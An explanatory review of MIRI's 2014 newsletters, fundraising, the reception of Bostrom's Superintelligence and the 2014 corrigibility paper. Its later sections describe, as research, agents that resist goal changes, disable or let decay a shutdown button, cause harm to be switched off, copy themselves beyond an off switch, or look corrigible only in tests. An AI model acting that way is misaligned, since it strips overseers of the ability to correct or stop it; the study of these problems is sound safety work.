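# MIRI's newsletters of July to December 2014: Superintelligence and the technical agenda

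## What the six newsletters reported and how MIRI raised its money

In 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that researched how to make sure an artificial intelligence much more capable than people would help them and not harm them. It sent its supporters a monthly newsletter. The issues of July to December 2014 cover the months in which the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* and MIRI wrote down its research programme. They also cover two fundraising drives, which together supplied nearly half of the year's donations.

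Until early 2013, MIRI was called the Singularity Institute and put much of its effort into building a movement. In its *2013 summer matching challenge* (2013), MIRI told donors about its new name and its shift from movement-building to research. But at the start of 2014, by its own count, it had only one full-time technical researcher. Luke Muehlhauser, the executive director, hired two more, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, who both started in April.

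MIRI used "superintelligence" to mean a system smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. Its researchers often modelled such a system as an agent with a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected number. If one action is certain to lead to an outcome worth 4, and another has an even chance of leading to an outcome worth 10 or 0, the agent takes the second, because its expected number is 5. The agent ignores anything the rule leaves out, however much people care about it, and a very capable agent would be very good at bringing about outcomes that the rule scores highly.

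"Friendly AI" was MIRI's older name for research on making advanced AI beneficial. By the end of 2014, MIRI also used the term "aligned" for smarter-than-human systems that reliably pursue goals beneficial to people. *MIRI posts its technical research agenda* reproduces the agenda's introduction, which describes reliable designs as "only beneficial if they are aligned with human interests".

### Strategy in mid-2014

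In June, Muehlhauser set out MIRI's plan for the rest of the year in *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014). MIRI would do less public outreach and leave most of it to others, chiefly the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) at MIT and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. He reasoned that their outreach had begun to work. AI researchers were starting to ask what the technical research agenda was and what their students could do about it, and MIRI was already developing an answer. Its goals for the next six to twelve months were therefore to produce more Friendly AI research, recruit more researchers and raise the money for both.

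MIRI's workshops had produced results and brought in both new hires, but people new to the research could contribute little at them. MIRI therefore planned to keep its workshops mostly for veterans and to help newcomers through a written overview of the agenda, tutorials in many cities, and MIRIx, a programme that paid for independently organised local groups to study MIRI's research problems. There were 8 of these groups in July, 10 in August, 13 in December and 14 by the following spring, by which time around 85 people, or about six per group, had attended at least one MIRIx workshop. MIRI wanted the groups mainly as a source of future employees, so even a small group would have been a success if it had one strong member.

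### The issues, month by month

Each newsletter gave research updates, then news updates, then other updates, most of them one line long with a link to something longer. Issues sent during or just after a fundraiser began with an appeal or thanks.

MIRI (2014) announced two technical reports in its newsletter of 1 July. "Distributions allowing tiling of staged subjective EU maximizers", by MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, summarised work from a workshop in May. MIRI explained that it deals with agents that maximise expected utility ("EU") over a series of choices made in stages. MIRI called an agent "tiling" if it brings about successors that decide by the same standards as itself, as identical tiles cover a floor. The second report, "Non-omniscience, probabilistic inference, and metamathematics", is about how a reasoner with limited computing power can assign probabilities to mathematical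 statements it has neither proved nor refuted.

The July issue also noted a book chapter by Bostrom and Yudkowsky on the ethics of AI. Its abstract, in MIRI's *New chapter in Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), distinguishes how to keep thinking machines from harming people and other morally relevant beings from what moral status the machines themselves have. Almost certainly in the same issue, MIRI advertised for a research fellow and three non-research staff: a science writer, an office manager and a director of development. The shortage of non-research staff would matter later.

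In *MIRI's August 2014 newsletter*, sent during the summer fundraiser, Muehlhauser (2014) appealed for donations and reported that the ten MIRIx groups were now in four countries and that Bostrom's book had been released in Britain. He also gave an account name for donations in stellars, a digital currency that the entrepreneur Jed McCaleb had just launched. McCaleb had given MIRI about $525,000 in 2013, which let the research programme grow sooner than Muehlhauser had planned.

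A month later the fundraiser was over, and Muehlhauser (2014) thanked more than 100 donors in *MIRI's September Newsletter*. He invited readers to an online reading group on Bostrom's book and pointed them to slides from MIRI's talks at the Effective Altruism Summit, a meeting of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. "Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence", a paper by Muehlhauser and Bill Hibbard, also appeared in September in *Communications of the ACM*, which MIRI described as the most-read peer-reviewed publication in computer science.

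By October the overview of the research agenda was in late draft. In *MIRI's October Newsletter*, Muehlhauser called the overview and its supporting papers the previous month's major project. He also recommended a post on Soares's blog, "Newcomblike problems are the norm". In a Newcomblike problem, someone has predicted the agent's choice and acted on the prediction, so what the agent can gain depends partly on what kind of decision-maker others took it to be. Soares argues that such situations are ordinary and that a theory of rational choice that handles them badly has a serious defect.

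The October issue also listed four new expert interviews, including one with John Fox, who had worked in medical AI since the 1970s and had spent years trying to get safety engineering into commercial systems. In Muehlhauser's interview *John Fox on AI safety* (2014), he called that effort unfinished business. Suppliers had concentrated on getting and keeping customers, and Fox concluded that the AI business would probably need regulation much as the pharmaceutical business does. He was optimistic about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities across many domains, but saw no convincing reason to believe that existing techniques could guarantee its safety. Those techniques help with situations that designers can anticipate, but people will expect a general system to handle hazards that its designers did not foresee. This is one person's judgment, but he based it on work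 in a field where safety failures injure patients, rather than on MIRI's theoretical work.

MIRI published 54 such interviews in 2014, but decided mid-year to give them lower priority because the returns seemed to be diminishing. It had begun nearly all the later ones in 2013 or early 2014, so the interviews in the autumn newsletters reflect the earlier strategy.

The November issue had the most new research. MIRI listed the paper "Corrigibility", on AI systems that cooperate when their makers try to correct them or shut them down, and a report by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, "UDT with known search order". In updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent chooses the best overall plan for responding to whatever it might observe and follows it, instead of deciding afresh after each observation. The issue also included a video of a decision theory talk by Soares and a comment on a *Financial Times* story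 about MIRI. Muehlhauser mentioned that the entrepreneur Elon Musk had been talking a good deal about the risk from AGI and had joined the advisory boards of CSER and FLI.

Muehlhauser returned to fundraising in *December newsletter*, which opened with the winter appeal. He also passed on an offer from the Center for Effective Altruism, which evidently found recruiting hard, as MIRI did. The Center would pay $1,000 to anyone who introduced it to a new person whom it then hired for one of five openings.

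### The two matching challenges

Both drives were matching challenges, in which large donors promise to add a dollar for each dollar that others give, up to a limit. The summer drive ran from 21 July to 15 August. Edwin Evans, Rick Schwall and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn put up $200,000 between them to match gifts (MIRI, 2014). The drive drew 116 donors and raised a little over $400,000, including the match. If the 116 exclude the matchers, their average gift was about $1,700. MIRI asked for the money to finish the agenda overview, write tutorials and papers, expand MIRIx, help plan a decision theory workshop at Cambridge and edit Yudkowsky's online essays into a book.

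The winter drive ran from 1 December to 10 January and was half the size. The investor Peter Thiel matched gifts up to $100,000, and 83 donors gave enough to use up the match, an average of about $1,200 each. Muehlhauser (2015) put the total at $200,000 in *January 2015 Newsletter*. MIRI said the target was smaller partly because of the terms of Thiel's pledge and partly because it had raised substantially more before December than in the previous year.

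In both appeals, MIRI told readers they could "double your impact" by giving. Taken literally, this means that a $100 gift leaves MIRI with $200 more than it would otherwise have had. That is true only if the matcher would have kept the second $100 had nobody given the first. The drive would also have to fall short of its limit without the gift, because otherwise another donor's money would have triggered the same match.

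The two drives differ on the first condition. In a footnote to the winter appeal, MIRI disclosed that Thiel had pledged $150,000 unconditionally and a further $100,000 on condition that other donors gave matching funds, so on his stated terms the $100,000 depended on them. The summer appeal has no such statement about Tallinn, Evans and Schwall. In the same post, MIRI thanked its supporters for winning more than $60,000 in prizes and matching funds during an online giving day that May, from sources that would not otherwise have given to it. MIRI was clearly aware of the distinction and drew it where it helped. The summer match was also the same size, $200,000, as one MIRI had run and filled a year earlier. That makes it look somewhat like money the donors had already set aside, though this is weak evidence, and only the three matchers could say what they would have done.

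The second condition weakens the claim for both drives. Let *q* be the chance that the matcher would have withheld the money, and *p* the chance that, without the gift, the drive would have missed its limit by that amount. If the two are independent, a $100 gift adds on average 100 × (1 + *pq*) dollars to MIRI's funds. In the winter drive *q* was close to 1. If a donor saw an even chance that others would fill any gap before 10 January, *p* was 0.5 and the gift was worth $150 to MIRI. With the same *p* and a *q* of 0.2, a summer gift was worth $110. These values are only illustrations. The summer drive finished above $400,000, so donors other than the matcher must have given more than the $200,000 that the match covered. In hindsight, MIRI would have received the full match without any one gift smaller than the excess.

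The value of the winter match also depends on what Thiel would have done with his $100,000 if the drive had failed. If he would have spent it on another good cause, the winter donors only moved it from that cause to MIRI, and the world gained only the difference between the two uses. Muehlhauser came close to this point in another footnote to the winter appeal, where he acknowledged that many donors would want to know whether a gift to MIRI did more good than a gift elsewhere, and offered to discuss it with them by telephone. "Double your impact" fairly describes the winter match only for a donor who believed that the drive might fail and that Thiel had no comparable use for the money. There is no good reason to accept that description of the summer match.

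### The year's accounts and Muehlhauser's verdict

MIRI raised $1,237,557 in contributions in 2014. The amounts below are approximate figures from MIRI's review of the year, and the last row is the remainder.

| Source | Amount | Share of the year |
|---|---|---|
| Summer challenge, including the match | $400,000 | 32% |
| Winter challenge, including the match | $200,000 | 16% |
| SV Gives, the one-day online drive in May | $175,000 | 14% |
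| Thiel Foundation, unconditional gift | $150,000 | 12% |
| Jed McCaleb | $105,000 | 8% |
| All other contributions | $207,557 | 17% |

The two matching challenges account for about 48% of the total. Thiel's match and unconditional gift together make up about 20%. Thiel, McCaleb and the three summer matchers supplied about 45% of the year's contributions, so MIRI depended heavily on a few people's continued interest. MIRI knew this, and its June plan included learning how to win large grants to diversify its funding, though it expected little from grants that year.

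The total was well short of the same plan's "stretch" goal of $1.7 million. It was also slightly below the 2013 total, but contributions grew a little if McCaleb's gifts are excluded from both years. Muehlhauser did not regard the shortfall as a failure, because MIRI had decided soon after setting the goal to concentrate on recruiting instead of fundraising, and he still thought that was the right choice.

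He was less satisfied with the recruiting. Outreach and strategic research had come out close to plan, but he wrote that the technical research programme had grown less than he had aimed for, mostly because MIRI lacked the staff to start new recruitment efforts. MIRI had put fundraising second so that it could recruit. It released 14 technical papers and reports in 2014, against 10 in 2013, 7 of which were unusually short, but his complaint was about the programme's growth, and after the two hires in April no further researcher joined until March 2015. His review does not list the tutorials MIRI had planned for many cities among the year's activities, and the book of Yudkowsky's essays was delayed until March 2015. MIRI had advertised for an office manager and a director of development in July, and in the spring of 2015 it was still looking for operations and development staff.

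## Bostrom's Superintelligence and its reception

*Superintelligence* went on sale in Britain on 3 July 2014, and Bostrom presented it that day at the Royal Society of Arts in London. In the August newsletter, Muehlhauser told American readers that the Kindle version was already available and the hardback would follow on 1 September. BillK (2014) wrote on a futurist mailing list that Amazon gave the date as 3 September. Bostrom began a ten-day American tour on 3 September, and the Future of Humanity Institute (2014) listed stops at Microsoft's research lab and Google's headquarters. The tour ended on 12 September in Berkeley, where MIRI (2014) hosted his talk and the television channel C-SPAN recorded it.

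Three days later the researcher Katja Grace opened the online reading group, which she ran "on behalf of MIRI", as she put it in *Superintelligence reading group*. Every Monday she posted a summary of about half a chapter on the discussion site LessWrong, with notes and questions for discussion. The group was open both to beginners and to people who had finished the book. By 22 December it had reached the chapter on different types of superintelligent system, and The Browser (2014), a digest of recommended articles, included her post.

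MIRI had a stake in the book's success. In October 2013 Muehlhauser told supporters that MIRI's document production team was helping to prepare the book for publication. The Slate Star Codex post *Tumblr on MIRI* (2014) describes it as based at least in part on MIRI's research and ideas. Muehlhauser also joined Bostrom as a guest when the philosophy podcast The Partially Examined Life (2015) discussed the book in January. So when MIRI answered the book's critics, it was defending its own position as well as Bostrom's.

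### The argument

Bostrom surveys several ways something could exceed human intelligence: AI, computer emulation of human brains, genetic enhancement, links between brains and computers, and large networks of people and machines. He considers AI the most plausible. Miles Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review for the journal *Futures*, attributes this to the advantages of software, which its makers can copy, edit and supply with more memory and processing power.

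In Bostrom's model, the speed of the climb from human level to far beyond it depends on two quantities. Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. With *I* for intelligence, *O* for optimisation power and *R* for recalcitrance,

d*I*/d*t* = *O* / *R*.

If *R* stays at 1 and the developers supply one unit of effort a year, intelligence rises by one unit a year. If the system instead does the work itself and supplies effort equal to its own intelligence, each gain speeds up the next, and intelligence doubles about every eight months. But if the work also gets harder in proportion to the intelligence already reached, the two effects cancel and growth is steady again. Whether growth is explosive therefore depends on how recalcitrance behaves, which nobody had measured. Bostrom considered a fast or moderate climb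 likely and did not rule out a slow one. If the climb were fast, one project might get so far ahead of the others that its system could achieve its goals, whatever they were, on a global scale.

Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" is about what those goals would be. He holds, with some caveats, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, because intelligence is the ability to reach goals and does not determine which ones to have. Brundage gives the example of someone as clever as Einstein whose only aim is to count the blades of grass in a yard. That would be very strange in a human being, but it is not contradictory, and a machine's designers choose its goals separately from its abilities.

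The "instrumental convergence thesis" is the claim that certain intermediate aims will probably help an agent achieve its final goal, whatever that goal is. These aims are surviving, acquiring resources, becoming more capable, improving its technology and keeping its goals unchanged. For example, a system whose goal is to compute digits of pi can expect to compute fewer of them if someone changes its goal, so it has a reason to prevent the change even if it has no fear of death or love of power.

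Together the two theses make the default outcome dangerous. People could easily give a system a goal that leaves out much of what they care about, and the system would then have reasons to take control of resources they need and to resist correction. *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* (Angela Chen, 2014) retells Bostrom's best-known illustration, a machine with the harmless-sounding goal of collecting paper clips. The machine makes itself smarter to collect more of them, and may end up turning the whole earth into a paper-clip factory. Limiting the goal to exactly one million paper clips would not solve the problem, because Bostrom's machine would then use up the universe's resources checking its count.

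People therefore have to solve the control problem before such a system exists, because afterwards it could stop them from trying again. Bostrom divides the remedies into two families. "Capability control" limits what a system can do. Its makers might cut it off from the outside world, keep it weak, or install tripwires that shut it down at signs of trouble. "Motivation selection" shapes the system's goals, for instance by giving it rules, keeping its ambitions small, or having it learn people's values. Bostrom regards capability control as at best a temporary help, since a system capable enough to be useful might find a way around the limits. Brundage reports that most of the intuitively appealing proposals prove surprisingly dangerous when Bostrom examines them, and that the better ones were not nearly detailed enough to build.

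### Musk, the press and Edge.org

Elon Musk, the book's most famous reader, made headlines in August 2014 by agreeing that AI is potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, according to GlyphSignal's *Superintelligence*, a copy of a Wikipedia article. He discussed the subject again at MIT that autumn, advising that "you have to be careful", according to the University of Georgia's *Newsletter 2015* (2015). A few months later, Muehlhauser (2015) reported in *February 2015 Newsletter* that Musk had given $10 million for research on making AI robust and beneficial, which the Future of Life Institute would distribute in grants. Brundage notes that $1.5 million of this was to go to a centre led by Bostrom.

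By Slate Star Codex's count, the *Guardian*, the *Telegraph*, *Salon*, the *Financial Times* and the *Economist* had also reviewed the book favourably by early October. According to GlyphSignal, it ranked seventeenth on the *New York Times* list of science books for August. That is a more modest success than the common description "*New York Times* bestseller" suggests, though a remarkable one for an academic philosopher writing about control problems. Richard Waters then wrote a story for the *Financial Times* about MIRI and others working on the subject. MIRI published comments on the story on 31 October, calling it a good piece and asking readers to read it before the comments.

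Critics published their objections on Edge.org, a site where scientists and writers discuss large questions. On 14 November, in *The Myth Of AI*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014) objected to what he saw as a new religion, in which a coming machine takes the place of a god and the people whose work supplies its data go unpaid. He also imagined cheap drones that kill people at random. He argued that it makes no difference to the victims whether terrorists or an AI direct the drones, so society should worry about the "actuator", the device that acts on the physical world, rather than the algorithm.

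Muehlhauser answered four days later in MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014). In a footnote, he compared Lanier's point to the idea that humans rule the planet because of their actuators rather than their intelligence. That is a fair reply to the general claim. Lanier's example works only because he assumes the dangerous device from the start, whereas Bostrom is concerned with a system that could find or build devices nobody had thought to guard. Muehlhauser did not address Lanier's separate complaint about unpaid contributors.

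The site's editor had mentioned Bostrom's book in his introduction and invited comments on Lanier's piece, and Muehlhauser suspected that several participants had not yet had time to read the book. The psychologist Steven Pinker objected that stories of AI disaster "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He argued that a clever machine need not want to depose anyone, because being smart is not the same as wanting something. Muehlhauser welcomed this as agreement with the orthogonality thesis, but replied with the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that taking over would be useful for almost any goal, so no lust for power is necessary. This answers Pinker's objection as he put it, but it does not show that the systems people build will pursue their goals without limit. For goals that do not call for a maximum, Muehlhauser only referred readers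 to the book. Pinker was still debating the question with Stuart Russell on a Future of Life Institute podcast in 2020.

### Is intelligence one quantity?

The most detailed criticism came from Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a review dated 23 October, Davis (2014) called Bostrom's opening chapters the best survey of their material he had seen, but found serious flaws in the rest. He thanked Muehlhauser, among others, for helpful feedback.

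Davis objected that Bostrom treats intelligence as a single quantity that can grow almost without bound. Davis wrote that Bostrom would call this a simplification, but that the expectation that intelligence will increase rapidly depends on it. Researchers had no useful measure of intelligence across animals, and brain size is a poor guide to power. Bostrom compares a superintelligence's advantage over people to a person's advantage over a mouse, and Davis asked what would follow if it were more like an elephant's advantage over a mouse. He also did not think that speed would help much, because a machine that runs a tenth as fast as another can do all the same things in ten times the time.

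MIRI replied early in 2015 with *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, which presents a version of the argument that does not need a single scale. This version, by the philosopher David Chalmers, starts from programming ability and argues that if people can write systems that program better than they do, those systems can write still better ones, and other reasoning abilities may improve along with programming. MIRI added that Bostrom offers his equations only as illustrations and says that one could represent a mind's abilities in many dimensions.

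MIRI had the stronger argument in the exchange about speed. Bostrom argues that a machine could physically run at least a million times faster than a brain. At that rate, a group of artificial scientists could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour and 2,700 years in a day, and their competitors could not wait for the slower machine to catch up. MIRI conceded in a note that thinking is not always the bottleneck. If a discovery requires a particle accelerator, somebody has to build it first, and people could then monitor the system more easily.

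MIRI's reply on the scale of intelligence only partly succeeds. It shows that the argument does not depend on measuring intelligence with a single number, but Davis had also said that the case for a *rapid* climb is weaker without one. MIRI divided this second issue into five questions, including whether gains in programming would come in cascades or repeatedly stall, and whether other abilities would keep up. These are better questions than whether intelligence is one thing, but MIRI did not answer them.

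Brundage collects three other doubts about the same gap. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence consists of many separate mental modules, so there is no one place to improve it and one project could not plausibly outrun the rest of the world. Grace, in the sixth week of the reading group, found surprisingly little evidence that more funding for a technology makes it progress faster, which weakens the link between effort and growth in Bostrom's equation. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suggested that machines might be held back by growing complexity, as human intelligence may be too. Brundage concluded that Bostrom had not settled the matter but had refuted the "null hypothesis", Bostrom's name for the view that people can go on ignoring the risk.

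*The Problem*, MIRI's more recent restatement of its case, does part of what Davis asked for. It no longer treats "human-level" AI as a useful stage and expects weak systems to have "a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills in different domains". That description fits the systems companies later built much better than a single rising line does. *The Problem* still expects strong systems to be well outside the human range, partly because a developer can often add ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. Davis was right that early progress would be uneven, but uneven abilities are no reason to expect progress to stop near the human level.

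### Is the danger too remote?

The physicist Lee Smolin wrote on Edge that people who worried about a coming AI seemed to offer nothing but a prediction based on Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip. Lanier made a similar point about exponential progress. Even if progress is accelerating, people can't conclude that they will reach a goal soon without knowing how far away it is.

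Muehlhauser agreed that it does not, and denied that MIRI or Bostrom had argued that way. He cited a survey of the most-cited living AI scientists, whose median estimates gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2024, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2070. He and Bostrom put more weight on later years than the scientists did. They wanted research to start at once because they expected the safety problem to need several decades of preparation.

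Russell made the same case in slides for his talks, answering "it's too soon to worry" by asking when people should start to worry about an asteroid due to hit the earth in 2066. Others had likened concern about AI to concern about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replied that the situation was more as if humanity were spending billions on moving to Mars "with no plan for what to breathe". He also recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933, the day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

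The asteroid is the best of these comparisons because it distinguishes when the danger arrives from when work has to begin. The Szilard story shows that a great expert can be badly wrong, but not how often, and other confident dismissals have turned out to be correct. Muehlhauser's reply answers Smolin completely. Its weak point was the claim that safety would take decades, which he supported in the post only by a comparison with climate change. AI has since advanced faster than either side expected. That refutes most of the objection, but it also undermines MIRI's plan, which counted on having those decades.

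### Would a clever machine understand what people mean?

Davis's remaining objection was that Bostrom treats intelligence as fairly easy to achieve and ethics as very hard. Bostrom had written that a programmer's definition of a moral term must ultimately reduce to machine operations and the contents of memory registers. Davis pointed out that the same is true of computer vision, which Bostrom assumes somebody will solve. He thought understanding ordinary human ethics was "one of the easier problems facing AI". A machine that was good at manipulating people would need to understand what they consider moral, and Davis could not see why it would then be hard to make the machine follow that morality.

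Davis proposed that the designers choose admirable people who are dead, so that the machine cannot influence their opinions, and tell it to do nothing that these people would have seriously disapproved of. He offered this as a minimum standard that would keep a machine from enslaving or exterminating anyone, and he preferred it to letting the machine look for a higher morality of its own.

MIRI's main reply was that a system can understand a morality without adopting it, just as someone can learn what a stranger wants without coming to want it too. This answers the last step of Davis's argument. A con man, for example, understands his victim's sense of decency very well and uses it against him. MIRI also pointed out that developers can easily see whether a vision program works, whereas people disagree about ethics, and that a system with bad values may be just as powerful. MIRI liked Davis's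 proposal more than one might expect, and Bostrom had endorsed something like it. The difficulty was when to define "approve". Before a very capable system exists, programmers have to write the definition themselves and will probably make mistakes. Once the system exists, they can ask it to work out the definition, but they need a reason to trust its answer.

Russell's view was somewhere between the two. In an essay for Edge, he wrote that learning human values did not seem intrinsically harder than learning how the rest of the world works. He expected a machine that began very uncertain about those values, and was cautious about risk, to talk with people at length before it did anything serious. Unlike Davis, he did not think that understanding human values would be enough to make a machine behave well. He gave a mathematical reason in his comment on Lanier's piece. A system that optimises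 something that depends on only some of the variables it can affect will often push the others to extreme values. For instance, a driverless car told only to minimise journey time would not account for its passengers' comfort or pedestrians' safety.

Large language models have since supported much of what Davis said about understanding. They learn from large amounts of human writing and can usually predict how people would judge an action, although no programmer has defined moral terms for them in memory registers. Bostrom's passage about registers now seems a poor guide to what is difficult. MIRI's distinction still holds, because developers still have to train a model to act on what it knows about people's values and check that it does so when nobody is monitoring it.

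If all this failed, Davis wanted an off switch. The builders could put a device inside the machine, out of its reach, that cuts the power on a signal or "triggers a small grenade". He thought this would be very easy. MIRI replied that such a button would work only alongside solutions to other problems, including how to make a system accept correction. The grenade would stop a machine that stayed in one place and whose owners knew when to press the button, but it would do little about one that had copied itself elsewhere or gave no cause for alarm until it was too late. Davis admitted that something can always go wrong, and he had no objection to restrictions that would halt AI research far short of human intelligence. Russell would not go nearly that far, because he thought regulating basic research was unworkable and misdirected.

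## The corrigibility paper of October 2014

MIRI released a paper on why a capable machine might stop people from switching it off on 18 October 2014, five days before the date on Davis's review. *New paper*, MIRI's announcement that day, describes corrigibility as "a new problem area in Friendly AI research", and the November newsletter also presented it as a new research area. MIRI's three researchers, Soares, Fallenstein and Yudkowsky, wrote the paper with Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute for a workshop on AI and ethics at the AAAI-2015 conference in Austin. The word came from Robert Miles, later known for his videos on AI safety, who had suggested "corrigible reasoning" in an online discussion that May.

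*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an agent corrigible if it "tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction", and sets four minimum requirements. The agent must tolerate, and preferably help with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive them. If a safety measure such as a shutdown button breaks, the agent should tend to repair it, or at least tell the programmers. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it modifies itself or builds new systems, so any agent it creates must be corrigible too.

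Most goals give an agent a reason to resist changes to them. Soares and colleagues reject the simple fix of adding penalties for deception and for blocking the button. An agent that gains from its programmers' false beliefs would look for ways to influence the programmers that its definition of deception did not cover. Soares and colleagues did not want to build a machine that runs such a search, even if they expected the search to fail. They compare adding the penalties to putting a refrigerating element in a toaster that burns bread.

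"Corrigibility" also rejects the idea of leaving the agent uncertain about its utility function. Suppose its task is to maximise people's "internal satisfaction", and the programmers expect to correct any mistake by saying that they are dissatisfied. The agent might investigate whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging them, because it is uncertain only about what satisfies people, not about whether satisfaction is the right goal.

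### The shutdown problem

Soares and colleagues study a small model in which the programmers can correct the agent only by pressing a shutdown button. The agent takes a first action, observes whether they have pressed it, and takes a second action. One utility function, *U*<sub>N</sub>, scores normal work. It is the programmers' first attempt to state their goals and may contain mistakes. Another, *U*<sub>S</sub>, rewards shutting down. The problem is to combine them into one function that makes the agent shut down after a press but gives it no reason to prevent or cause a press. The agent should build other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too, and should otherwise maximise *U*<sub>N</sub>.

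The obvious combination uses *U*<sub>N</sub> if nobody presses the button and *U*<sub>S</sub> if somebody does. Suppose normal work is worth 10, shutting down is worth 2, and the chance of a press is 0.5. Leaving the button alone is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. Disabling it takes some effort, which lowers the value of normal work to 9, but the agent disables it anyway because a certain 9 is better than an expected 6.

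A larger reward for shutting down helps only up to a point. If shutdown is worth *c*, leaving the button alone is worth 5 + 0.5*c*, so the agent does better by disabling it whenever *c* is below 8. The paper's first theorem gives the same threshold for these numbers. If *c* is above 10, the agent does better by making sure the button is pressed. An agent that could not reach the button might then do harm on purpose to get its programmers to press it.

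Setting *c* to exactly 10 removes both incentives, but only while normal work stays worth 10. If the agent wins a lottery and can expect 100 from normal work, it again has a reason to prevent a button press. If a setback leaves it expecting 3, it has a reason to cause one.

### Utility indifference

Armstrong's technique, utility indifference, adjusts the reward for shutdown to match the agent's prospects. After a press, the agent receives *U*<sub>S</sub> plus a correction *f* that depends on its first action, *a*<sub>1</sub>:

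*f*(*a*<sub>1</sub>) = E[*U*<sub>N</sub> | no press; *a*<sub>1</sub>] − E[*U*<sub>S</sub> | press; *a*<sub>1</sub>].

E is the expected value given the condition after the bar. The first term makes up for the normal work the agent loses, and the second subtracts whatever the agent expects to get from shutting down.

In the example, *f* is 10 − 2 = 8 if the agent leaves the button alone. A press then gives it 2 + 8 = 10, the same as no press. Leaving the button alone is therefore worth 10 and disabling it is still worth 9, so the agent leaves it alone. It also shuts down after a press, because its second action cannot change *f* and so it takes the action that scores highest under *U*<sub>S</sub>. Soares and colleagues prove that the value of any first action reduces to E[*U*<sub>N</sub> | no press; *a*<sub>1</sub>]. Until it sees a press, the agent behaves exactly like one that maximises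 *U*<sub>N</sub> and believes the button will never be pressed.

Such an agent gains nothing from a working button. Suppose upkeep lowers the value of normal work from 10 to 9.9. If the agent maintains the button, the correction *f* is 7.9 and the total is 9.9 whether or not the programmers press it. If the agent lets the button decay, the total is 10, so it lets the button decay. A severe penalty in *U*<sub>S</sub> would not change this. If the programmers press the dead button, the agent carries on, and the value of that outcome under *U*<sub>S</sub> is −1,000, then the correction rises to 1,010 and the agent still gets 10.

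The agent's successors and tools have the same defect. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that writes software to run heavy machinery on a building site. The agent would not accept the slightest inconvenience to make the machinery stop on command. They thought this failure would be hard to repair because it comes from the compensation that makes the agent indifferent. Armstrong's version of the technique avoids this failure, but leads the agent to act as if it held false beliefs and to take bad gambles.

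The agent can also gain by "managing the news". Suppose normal work is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An agent that only watches the coin expects 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button after tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so E[*U*<sub>N</sub> | no press] is 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, although the arm cannot affect the coin. An agent that cannot reach its button might instead commit itself to destructive acts whenever things go badly, so that people shut it down then.

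Soares and colleagues thought counterfactual reasoning might solve this. The agent would work out what would have happened without the button press, holding the coin's result fixed. The arm would then be worth no more than 5, and the agent would have no reason to build it. But maintaining the button would still take 0.1 from the agent and give it nothing in return, so the agent would still let the button decay.

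Even with a good way to combine the functions, the programmers would still have to define shutdown. An agent putting up a building could endanger people if it dropped its controls at once, but if it had to dismantle the building first, parts of the agent would have to stay active for days. Soares and colleagues concluded that the problem was "wide open" and that a solution might have to abandon utility maximisation entirely.

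### MIRI's later account and its critics

MIRI held workshops on the problem, and one participant was a mathematician who had won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but nobody came up with a really good idea. MIRI describes this in *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI also regrets presenting the problem as one about shutdown, and would now prefer a name like "preference-learning problem". The general question is how a machine could let people's feedback change its preferences without manipulating those people or removing the mechanism that lets them change it. The machine should also not predict where their feedback will lead and then ignore them when they say they have made a mistake.

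Another MIRI supplement, *"Intelligent" (Usually) Implies "Incorrigible"*, draws a much stronger conclusion. It calls corrigibility "anti-natural", because the kind of thinking that gets around technical obstacles also gets around a programmer's restrictions. It adds that training may produce only behaviour that looks corrigible in tests, and that AI companies are unlikely to achieve corrigibility that lasts through the transition to superintelligence.

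Several participants in a LessWrong discussion, *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, objected that the original paper considers only agents that maximise expected utility. Jan Kulveit argued that expected utility theory describes people, companies and language models badly, partly because it ignores the resources that computation uses. Others defended it as the best available theory of rational agents. One critic replied that the lack of a better theory is no reason to trust this one's predictions about AI.

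The objection only slightly weakens the paper, which predicted that its framework would "look nothing like" the eventual one. It is stronger against MIRI's later confidence. The failure of a few utility functions in a three-step model is weak evidence about systems that companies train, though it does show an incentive that such a system could acquire if it came to pursue goals over long periods.

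Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, is less sure than Yudkowsky and Soares that the attempt must fail. He proposes making corrigibility the system's only goal instead of a constraint on other goals. A roughly corrigible system might then help its makers correct its remaining faults and so become more corrigible. Harms does not know whether this tendency would be stronger than the pull away from corrigibility. He thinks people would have to test it, which he considers so risky that he would much rather nobody built superintelligence.

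### Other designs

Russell and MIRI's Patrick LaVictoire took up the subject in *Corrigibility in AI systems*, a MIRI research proposal. In 2017 Russell and three colleagues published the "off-switch game", which returns to the idea of uncertainty. Suppose a machine estimates that its plan is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6 to a person who knows which it is. Carrying out the plan regardless is worth 2 on average. If the machine lets the person switch it off, the person stops the plan if it is worth −6, and the average rises to 5, so the machine has a reason to keep the switch working.

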